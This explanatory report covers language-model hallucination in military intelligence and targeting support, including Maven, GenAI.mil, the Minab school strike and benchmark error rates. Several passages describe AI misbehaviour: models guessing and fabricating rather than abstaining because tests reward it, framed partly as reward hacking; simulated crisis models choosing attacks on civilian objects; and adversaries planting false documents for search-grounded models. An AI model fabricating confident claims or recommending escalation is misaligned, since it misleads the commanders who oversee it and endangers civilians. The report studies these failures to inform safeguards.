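# Language model hallucination in military intelligence and decision support, compared with consumer chatbot use

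## What language models do in intelligence and command staffs

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces an answer word by word. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a language model that people talk to. More than a billion people use chatbots, mostly for everyday questions. The US Department of Defense has been issuing them to its workforce since December 2025, and military planners use language models built into their software for choosing targets and preparing operations. Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound fluent and confident, an error researchers call hallucination. In a military headquarters, the person reading the false statement may be an analyst writing a report or a general deciding whether to strike.

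### How a language model produces an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Given only the words "The brigade's fuel trucks are heading for the", a model will probably rate "front" or "border" highly, because similar sentences in its training text tend to end that way. This step does not look up where the trucks are. Developers train the models further to make their answers more useful and more often true, and current chatbots can work through a problem at length or search the web before they reply. But they still generate the reply one token at a time, and it reads just as smoothly when it is wrong.

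Grounding means giving the model documents to answer from, so that a reader can check its claims against them. The usual technique, retrieval-augmented generation, uses software to search a collection for relevant passages and add them to the model's input with the question. If a retrieved radio intercept mentions a bridge, "bridge" becomes a likely next word. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, works this way with web pages and documents that users upload, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Grounding helps a good deal, but the search can miss the passage that matters, the model can misstate a passage that the search found, and an answer drawn from a false document will be false even if it cites the document correctly.

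### From an intercept to an order

Suppose a receiver picks up a short radio call in which an enemy officer tells a fuel convoy to wait at a bridge until dark. This step, called collection, needs no language model. Speech software can then transcribe the recording and a language model can translate the transcript into English, which introduces the model's wording into the intelligence process.

An analyst then reads the translation alongside satellite pictures, older reports and other available material. A model can summarise a month of intercepts from the same unit, or answer questions about the files, such as whether the unit has used that bridge before. The analyst decides what the call means (perhaps that an attack is a day or two away) and how sure to be. That judgement goes into an intelligence product, a report in a standard format that an intelligence organisation circulates to those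 who act on it. A model can draft this report too. Its readers usually get the conclusion and a short note on its sources, but seldom the recording.

At headquarters, officers use the product to work out courses of action, the staff term for alternative plans, such as striking the convoy at the bridge, moving a battalion, or continuing to watch. A model can also propose and compare these plans, and the commander picks one. By then, a language model may have processed the contents of one radio call five times, and someone may or may not have checked each output against its input.

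In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked a chatbot, Microsoft Copilot, about its own military uses and judged the replies themselves. They also tested it on some of these tasks. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well, and kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats. When they repeated a conversation on another day, however, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason, which they saw as a major concern for any military application. They concluded that summarising and drafting are the natural uses, and they were much less enthusiastic about fast-moving situations. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so their assessment of what models can do is dated, but their list of tasks is still close to what the Pentagon's suppliers sell.

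A decision-support system is software that analyses data or suggests actions to a person who makes the decision. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, uses a hypothetical example to show how one built on the newest models would work. Analysts ask the system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from people living nearby, and returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, this time only for aircraft already on station, and the new plan involves a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target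 escapes. The example illustrates the paper's argument that although a person authorises the attack, the program has already shaped the choice that this person sees.

Suggesting plans is also harder for a model than translating. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about what people will do. Software can calculate how far a shell will fly, but nobody has an accurate model of what the enemy will do next, or much directly observed data about it, and no software will remove all of the uncertainty. A linguist can confirm a translation of the convoy officer's words the same afternoon, while a forecast of the enemy's next move can't be confirmed until the enemy makes it.

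### Maven, and where the two kinds of AI meet

Language models were a late addition to military targeting. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, focused on image recognition. According to Lawfare, a startup took $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos and impressed the deputy secretary of defense with a demonstration in which a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a specific object showed up.

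The current platform, Maven Smart System, is much larger, and the data company Palantir supplies its core software. The fullest public account of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Much of what the system does is data fusion, which means combining many feeds on one map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search live satellite and drone video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one, and people check the labels. Another algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or weapons that could strike a target, and none of these functions requires a language model.

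Palantir added language models as a further layer. One tool answers users' questions about documents they have uploaded, and another gives assistants access to an organisation's own information. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from the image-recognition models, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. In a March 2026 demonstration, Palantir fed in detections from drone sensors, and a language-model agent recommended what to do next. The language models turn the image-recognition models' labelled boxes into sentences, which are harder to check. An analyst who doubts a yellow box can look at the picture inside it, but checking a sentence such as "vehicle activity at the depot has doubled since Tuesday" means going back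 through the detections and counting.

Nearly all the published figures for Maven are about speed and staffing. CSIS reports that US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. These figures don't measure how often the faster process picks the wrong target.

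The language model inside Maven has so far been Anthropic's Claude. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, one Anthropic official worried most that the company had never validated the model as reliable for compiling target lists. Anthropic's staff learned only afterwards that planners had used the company's tools to prepare the US raid on Venezuela in January 2026. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over the terms of use and is working to replace Claude. CSIS notes that Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks. A replacement would raise the same concern about reliability unless someone tests it for compiling target lists.

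Some intelligence may already reach commanders without an analyst reviewing it. 3DTested (2026) quotes Frank Whitworth, who led the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping, as planning for Maven to send out "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. But Whitworth spoke of a "template", which could well mean a fixed form that software fills with detections, so the quote is weak evidence that a language model writes these reports.

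### Adoption in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In it he ordered seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network and GenAI.mil. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it). GenAI.mil is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at all levels of classification. Hegseth wants each new model in use within 30 days of its public release. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

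GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Officials have given inconsistent counts of GenAI.mil's users. Around the middle of the year, the Pentagon's technology chief put the number at 1.5 million people a day, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. But in June the department's AI office, CDAO (2026), counted 1.6 million people who had ever used the platform. In September a deputy undersecretary said 1.7 million people had ever used it and about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. A day later, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users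 in a single week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, which is not consistent with the 1.7 million total unless the officials were counting different things.

The lower September figures seem the safest, and the prompt count supports them. CDO Magazine reported that by May, 1.3 million users had sent 57 million prompts, or about 44 each in five and a half months. Many users had joined late, so the weekly rate was somewhat higher than this average implies, but most people still used it lightly. Fortune (2026) judged in June that the quality of the resulting work was still unclear.

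Most of this is office work. Staff use the portal for job descriptions, travel forms and reports to Congress, and a bad draft of a job description affects them much as it would a civilian. Maven is smaller but more consequential. It had more than 100,000 users by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), up from about 20,000 in May 2025. All the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, use it for intelligence and operations data (Defense One, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The gap between the portal and Maven may close, since the Pentagon also plans to put the newest commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

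Evidence from other countries is thinner. CSIS reports that NATO allies also use Maven Smart System. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point to growing use of AI decision support in Gaza and Ukraine, without separating language models from other kinds of AI. The French admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's command for modernising its forces, told Defense One that users must be able to critique what AI shows them and "be sure you are not fooled by a sort of false presentation of things". The private Chinese company MizarVision claims to have located US weapons and equipment in the Middle East in the run-up to the Iran war. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company does not list its clients, and it analyses satellite images and the tracking signals of ships and aircraft, which sounds more like image recognition and data fusion than a chatbot.

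Consumer chatbots have far more users than military systems. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion a week, according to a figure its consumer product lead gave the newsletter Big Technology, cited in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). That is about 700 times the number of people who have ever tried GenAI.mil and about 12,000 times the number of Maven users. People use ChatGPT to make pictures, have spoken conversations, and ask questions they used to type into a search engine, including ones about money and health. ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many of these queries as Google does.

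A person asking about a drug dose at home and an officer asking about a convoy may be using closely related models, and either can get a fluent but false answer. Does the same kind of error carry a different risk in the two settings, and if so, why?

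## What a hallucination is, and which errors are something else

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact and that its sources do not support. Those sources are the documents it received with the question or, if it received none, its training text. A source supports a statement if a careful reader could accept the statement based on that source. This definition is narrower than the one many people use, which covers any wrong answer from a chatbot. It is more useful in a headquarters because several other errors look the same on the page but need different safeguards.

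### Contradiction, fabrication and overreach

In the earlier radio call, an enemy officer tells a fuel convoy to wait at a bridge until dark. If a model receives the transcript and writes that the convoy will cross at noon, it has contradicted its source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a contradiction. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. Anyone can catch this kind of error by comparing the answer with the source.

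If the model writes that the convoy has 14 trucks, and no file gives a number, it has fabricated the figure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. A fabrication is harder to catch than a contradiction because the reader has no passage to compare it with. The safeguard is to require a quoted passage for every claim and strike out any claim without one.

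Overreach is a conclusion that goes further than true evidence allows. For example, a model might read an accurate report of a convoy taking fuel to a brigade and write that the brigade will attack at dawn, although a brigade about to withdraw needs fuel too. Overreach counts as hallucination when the model states the conclusion as fact. If the model writes that an attack is likely and gives its reasons, it has made an estimate, which can be wrong without being fabricated. The difference can be a single word such as "likely", which a person or program may drop when shortening the text. Checking the citations won't catch overreach because the cited passages are genuine, so an analyst has to ask what else could explain the same evidence.

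### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. It can learn spelling this way, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only know the ones it has seen, and it will have missed many. A statistical result due to Alan Turing holds that if 20% of the items in a sample have appeared only once, roughly 20% of future items will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

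This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. It assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in that text, as they tend to after pretraining. Models rarely get a capital city wrong, because capitals appear so often in the training text. No training text contains the position of a fuel convoy last night, so a model without access to current reports can only decline to answer or guess.

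In the second stage, post-training, developers try to make the model more useful and truthful, and measure their progress with standard tests. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, either by declining to answer or by saying it doesn't know. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who select for high scores will therefore tend to select models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

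*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

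Grounding doesn't remove this incentive, because when the search finds nothing, a test of this kind still rewards a guess.

### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for mistakes and to state the price in the question. The instructions name a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score from answering is

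q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence, q, exceeds the threshold, t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. The table gives the expected score from answering at four thresholds.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
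| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

(The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. The *Nature* version gives 3.) Even a penalty of 1 reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models. Per 100 questions, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2.

The assumption that "I don't know" does no harm fits a headquarters badly, because a staff that gets no answer about a convoy may miss an attack. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. If "I don't know" loses 1 point instead of scoring zero, the model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 80%, rather than 90%. The right threshold therefore depends on the decision, and someone who understands the decision has to set it.

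So far, models respond to a threshold only partly as they should. In the *Nature* paper's test of four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), each question stated the scoring rule. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is lower than they would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

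The same experiment showed why developers might not fix this. It tested a simple check: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score.

Training can help a model follow a stated confidence threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, set out to explain why an earlier team had failed to train one model to follow many thresholds. The usual training algorithm has the model answer each question several times and rescales the scores within that group. If the group contains only right and wrong answers, with no abstentions, the rescaling gives a penalty of 9 the same effect as a penalty of 1. He and colleagues removed that step and kept the largest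 penalties from dominating the training. When they then raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, their small model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. That is an improvement, but a user who asked for at most one wrong answer in ten would still have got nearly two. *I-CALM* (2026) instead puts the payoffs into the prompts of already trained models, with no retraining.

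*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both missing knowledge and the reward for answering, but do not separate the two by experiment. The paper compares questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model has about equally little information in both cases, but an honest reply would be different. Separating the two causes matters in practice because documents can supply missing knowledge but do not correct a habit of guessing.

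A commercial objection, made in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, is that people would quickly give up on a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to 30% of their queries. That may well be true of consumers, but an intelligence staff could reasonably prefer such a chatbot. The staff mostly gets models from the consumer industry, though, and if the objection is right, that market rewards more guessing than a headquarters should accept.

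### A guess that turns out to be true

Suppose the convoy does have exactly 14 trucks, but the model had no evidence for that number. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so the model's answer would not count as one. It would count under a common alternative they mention, which covers anything that neither the training text nor the prompt supports. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, whether or not the statement is true.

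If a hallucination must lack support from both the sources and the facts, the figure of 14 trucks is not a hallucination, because it happens to be correct. Under this definition, a hallucination rate counts errors. But the analyst has no more reason to trust the figure. A program that guesses 3,650 birthdays at random will get about ten right, and nothing in its answers shows which ten.

The analyst should therefore mark the figure as unsupported, and check it or delete it without waiting to learn whether it was right. A correct guess is usually harmless to a consumer, but it can do damage in intelligence because it has no provenance (the record of where a claim came from and what was done to it). If a second report mentions 14 trucks, nobody can tell whether it confirms the first report or copies it.

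### Inconsistency and escalation

A model that gives different answers to the same question on different days is inconsistent but not necessarily wrong. When Copilot's suggestions changed between Johansson and Riihonen's two conversations, both sets could have been reasonable, just as two competent staff officers may propose different plans. Inconsistency is better evidence of error on questions of fact, because if a model gives three different birthdays for one person, at least two must be wrong.

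The safeguard is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because models can repeat popular misconceptions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an error which recurs in every answer can escape any method based on agreement. For example, if a model always misreads an abbreviation for "fuel" as "ammunition", all ten of its answers will contain the same mistake.

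A tendency to recommend escalation is a fault of judgement, and a model can have it while getting every fact right. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose actions for the countries involved. All three models tested sometimes attacked civilian objects, with an average of 3.47 attacks per simulation for Llama 3.1 and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. A score for the civilian casualties the models tolerated rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. All three models are now old, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. But the results do show that the choice of model can affect how much the recommended plans harm civilians.

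Fact-checking would not catch a bad recommendation such as "strike the convoy now", because advice is neither true nor false. Guarding against one requires testing the model's choices before deployment, limiting what it may propose, and having a commander and a lawyer who are free to reject the proposal.

### When the source is false

If an army scout mistakes one bridge for another and reports in good faith that the convoy is at the wrong one, a model that summarises the report accurately will produce a false sentence. The model has not hallucinated, because its source supports the claim. Kalai and colleagues don't need to distinguish false statements from unsupported ones, because their theory assumes that the training text contains no errors, which makes every false statement unsupported. Intelligence files are full of errors, and a model that is faithful to them will pass those errors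 on. To catch them, the staff need a second source whose mistakes don't depend on the first, such as a drone picture of the bridge, rather than a better model.

Hallucinations are harder to identify when the enemy is lying. Suppose the officer on the radio knows that someone is listening and gives orders to a convoy that does not exist. A model could reasonably summarize the call as "The officer told a convoy to wait at the bridge." If it leaves out the speaker and writes "A convoy is waiting at the bridge," the summary looks like a shorter version of the same information, but it is a hallucination. The statement is false, and the transcript does not support it, because a careful reader would not accept the enemy's word as proof.

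The first safeguard against planted deception is to keep every claim attributed to whoever made it. The second is to look for confirmation through a channel the enemy does not control. Outside confirmation matters more when a model searches for its own material, because an adversary can publish false documents where the search is likely to find them, so five web pages that agree about the convoy may all have the same author.

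Stale data is a milder version of the same problem, since the source used to be right. The safeguard is to date every record and recheck old ones before anyone acts on them. The most serious recent case is a US missile strike on a school.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 180, and most of the dead were children. US forces were using Maven, which had Claude built in, to help select targets, and people soon suspected that AI had played a part. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times.

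The Pentagon's findings have reached the public only through leaks. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The account below therefore relies mostly on unnamed officials.

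They agree that the central failure was that US records still listed the building as a military site. It had stood inside the compound of a Revolutionary Guard naval base until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

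Accounts of AI's role have shifted. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base was a fixed target, the kind that people list long before a war.

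Later leaks again raised the role of software. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's sources listed over-reliance on AI as one cause alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts, a much weaker claim than the one in Erfan's headline.

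凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting, contains the most specific claim about AI, that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which the alerts existed and officials ignored them. The two accounts may concern different programs or people, but outsiders can't tell without the full report.

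There is even less evidence about the language model. The New York Times wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with the other two accounts. None of the three mentions anything Claude wrote about the school. Claude may have summarised a file on the site, helped to rank it, or had no part.

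If the model did write "this is a naval facility", the sentence would be false, but the error would be a faithful repetition of stale data from the official database. However, if the record carried an old date and the model turned "was a naval facility in 2013" into "is a naval facility", that would be overreach, and a hallucination. No public account suggests that this happened. On present evidence, Minab is a case of stale data, and perhaps of misplaced trust in software, and should not be cited as a language model hallucination.

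The usual remedies for hallucination would not have prevented the strike on the school. Grounding would have pointed the model to the incorrect database, and checking its citations would have revealed no problem. A recent satellite image would have helped, as would linking the analyst's note to the target list. The school also had its own website, and Albergotti argues that an internet search could have prevented the strike. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

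But people still have to look at the anomalies. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month of the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

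## How often models and human analysts get intelligence work wrong

The published figures for Maven mostly measure speed, so any estimate of how often a language model would mislead an intelligence staff has to start with tests on civilian questions. The newest tests give failure rates for leading models from about 2% to more than 60%. Much of that spread arises because the tests define failure differently and divide by different totals.

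### Recalling facts without documents

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tests models on factual questions about law, health, business, software and other fields, without giving them documents to consult. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The rate is 59% for OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

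That doesn't mean Astra gets most questions wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which leads this test, got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions). So out of every 100 questions, it answered about 12 wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9. Its hallucination rate is about 57% because it counts those 12 wrong answers as a share of the 21 questions the model didn't get right. Astra is less accurate and has a slightly higher hallucination rate, so it must get somewhat more than 12 in 100 wrong.

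The previous Claude model, Claude Fable 5.1, did worse. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That works out at 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 4%. The table converts all three results to answers per 100 questions. The limits for Gemini follow from its hallucination rate and its net score, which is no higher than 64.

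| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (older question set) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | at most 65 | at most 4 | at least 33 | 4% |

A low hallucination rate is no proof of a useful model. Third on the list, at 8%, is LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably earns its place by declining most of the questions. But whether Claude or Gemini is the better choice depends on what a wrong answer costs. If it costs 9 points, as in the strictest scoring rule described earlier, Claude's answers would earn 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 points per 100 questions, which is worse than declining them all. Gemini would beat that with as few as 20 right answers. (Claude might abstain more if the questions stated the penalty.)

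These numbers go out of date quickly. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so models have probably improved since then by more than the difference in scores.

### Staying faithful to supplied documents

An analyst will more often hand the model a file and ask what is in it. The company Vectara tests this by having models summarise documents and using another program to look for claims that the document doesn't support. The error rate is the share of summaries that fail this check. CodingFleet, a software company's blog, gave Vectara's figures in May 2026 as 9.3% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.5% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. These figures are second-hand, and newer models have since replaced the two larger ones,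 so one bad summary in ten is at best a rough guide to the models of spring 2026. Because the rate is per summary, a long summary with one invented number counts the same as one that is false throughout.

Longer documents are much harder for models. GDP.pdf, a test from the company Surge AI, requires models to combine evidence from the text, tables, charts and footnotes of 100 documents totaling 4,592 pages. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, about 13 per document, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all the criteria for that task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra got credit for 33.2% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol for 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 for 26.2%.

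Not all of the other two-thirds of Astra's answers are hallucinations, since an answer also fails if it leaves out one exclusion from a footnote. The score is also less bad than it looks, because a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 on only about a third of tasks. But an intelligence report can also fail because of one omission. A summary of a month of intercepts can get the unit, the place and the equipment right and still mislead its reader by omitting the message that cancelled the move. Checking the claims in the summary won't reveal that omission.

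### Getting the same thing right every time

An analyst who gets a good answer from a model will tend to assume that it can be trusted with similar questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 simple prompts in 136 groups of four, where the prompts in a group differ only in details such as names or layout. For example, one prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models, without search or other tools.

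The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A stricter score measures the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four prompts in a group four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. It also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

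On average, about half the shortfall came from prompts a model failed all six times, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right. A user could not easily have predicted where a model would fail. In most groups where a leading model made errors, it failed one prompt and answered the other three correctly every time.

Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, usually by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. Many were off by one, and partly hidden objects were a common cause. This is a concern for anyone who wants a chatbot to count vehicles under trees, although Maven uses dedicated image-recognition models for such work. More reasoning time helped a lot with text and symbols but very little with images. CodingFleet reports that reasoning makes hallucination two to three times worse on the benchmarks it looked at. Both could be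 true, since longer reasoning may help a model solve a puzzle but lead it to invent details when it works from a document.

### Why these rates may not carry over

All of these tests have an answer key, but many intelligence questions have none, or none that the model could have learned. The hallucination rate is the more relevant score for such questions. When a model without current reports has to say where a fuel convoy was last night, nearly all its responses fall into that rate's denominator. If Claude Fable 5.2 behaved there as it does on public questions, it would give a wrong answer more than half the time rather than one time in eight. It would probably do better than that, because a question about last night's secret movements is easier to recognise as unanswerable than one about an obscure court case, but the true figure can't be worked out from the published score.

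Giving a model the source files helps, but intelligence files differ from the documents used in tests. Two reports may place the same battalion in different towns. The model should then describe the disagreement, but a test with one correct answer gives no credit for that. Some sources will be lying. A unit's code words may not appear in the model's training data, and an analyst may have only three lines of intercept, whereas a civilian benchmark supplies a 46-page document.

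The model may also be older or smaller than the strongest commercial models, which run in large data centres. Some of these are now available on classified networks, but an isolated intelligence network may not be allowed any outside connection. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a system for the Brazilian Air Force to use in this situation. It had to run on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which limited them to models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all well behind today's best.

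However, test designers pick questions that models find hard, and Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. Analysts also make many easy requests, such as turning a page of notes into a paragraph. The real error rate could therefore be lower than the published rates for routine drafting and much higher for the questions a commander most wants answered. Finding out would require tests on military tasks, and few of those are public.

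### Tests on military tasks

Dantas and colleagues ran a small comparison of language models and human analysts. Brazilian analysts use a technical manual to help them identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance pictures. The test had ten multiple-choice questions on the manual's basics, electromagnetic waves and antennas. Four trained image analysts answered them with the manual at hand, and three language models answered them with software that searched the manual for relevant passages.

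| | Right out of 10 | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Four analysts | 10, 10, 10 and 8 | 15 to 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters), letter only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, with a written justification | 8 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion), letter only | 8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a written justification | 8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), letter only | 7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, with a written justification | 5 | 7.4 |

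The paper's abstract says that the system "matches the human score", but it matches only the lowest of the four analysts' scores. Together the analysts got 2 of 40 answers wrong, or 5%, while the best models each got 2 of 10 wrong. With only ten questions, a model that misses two could have a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The speed advantage also shrinks when the model has to generate an explanation, which an analyst would need to check the answer.

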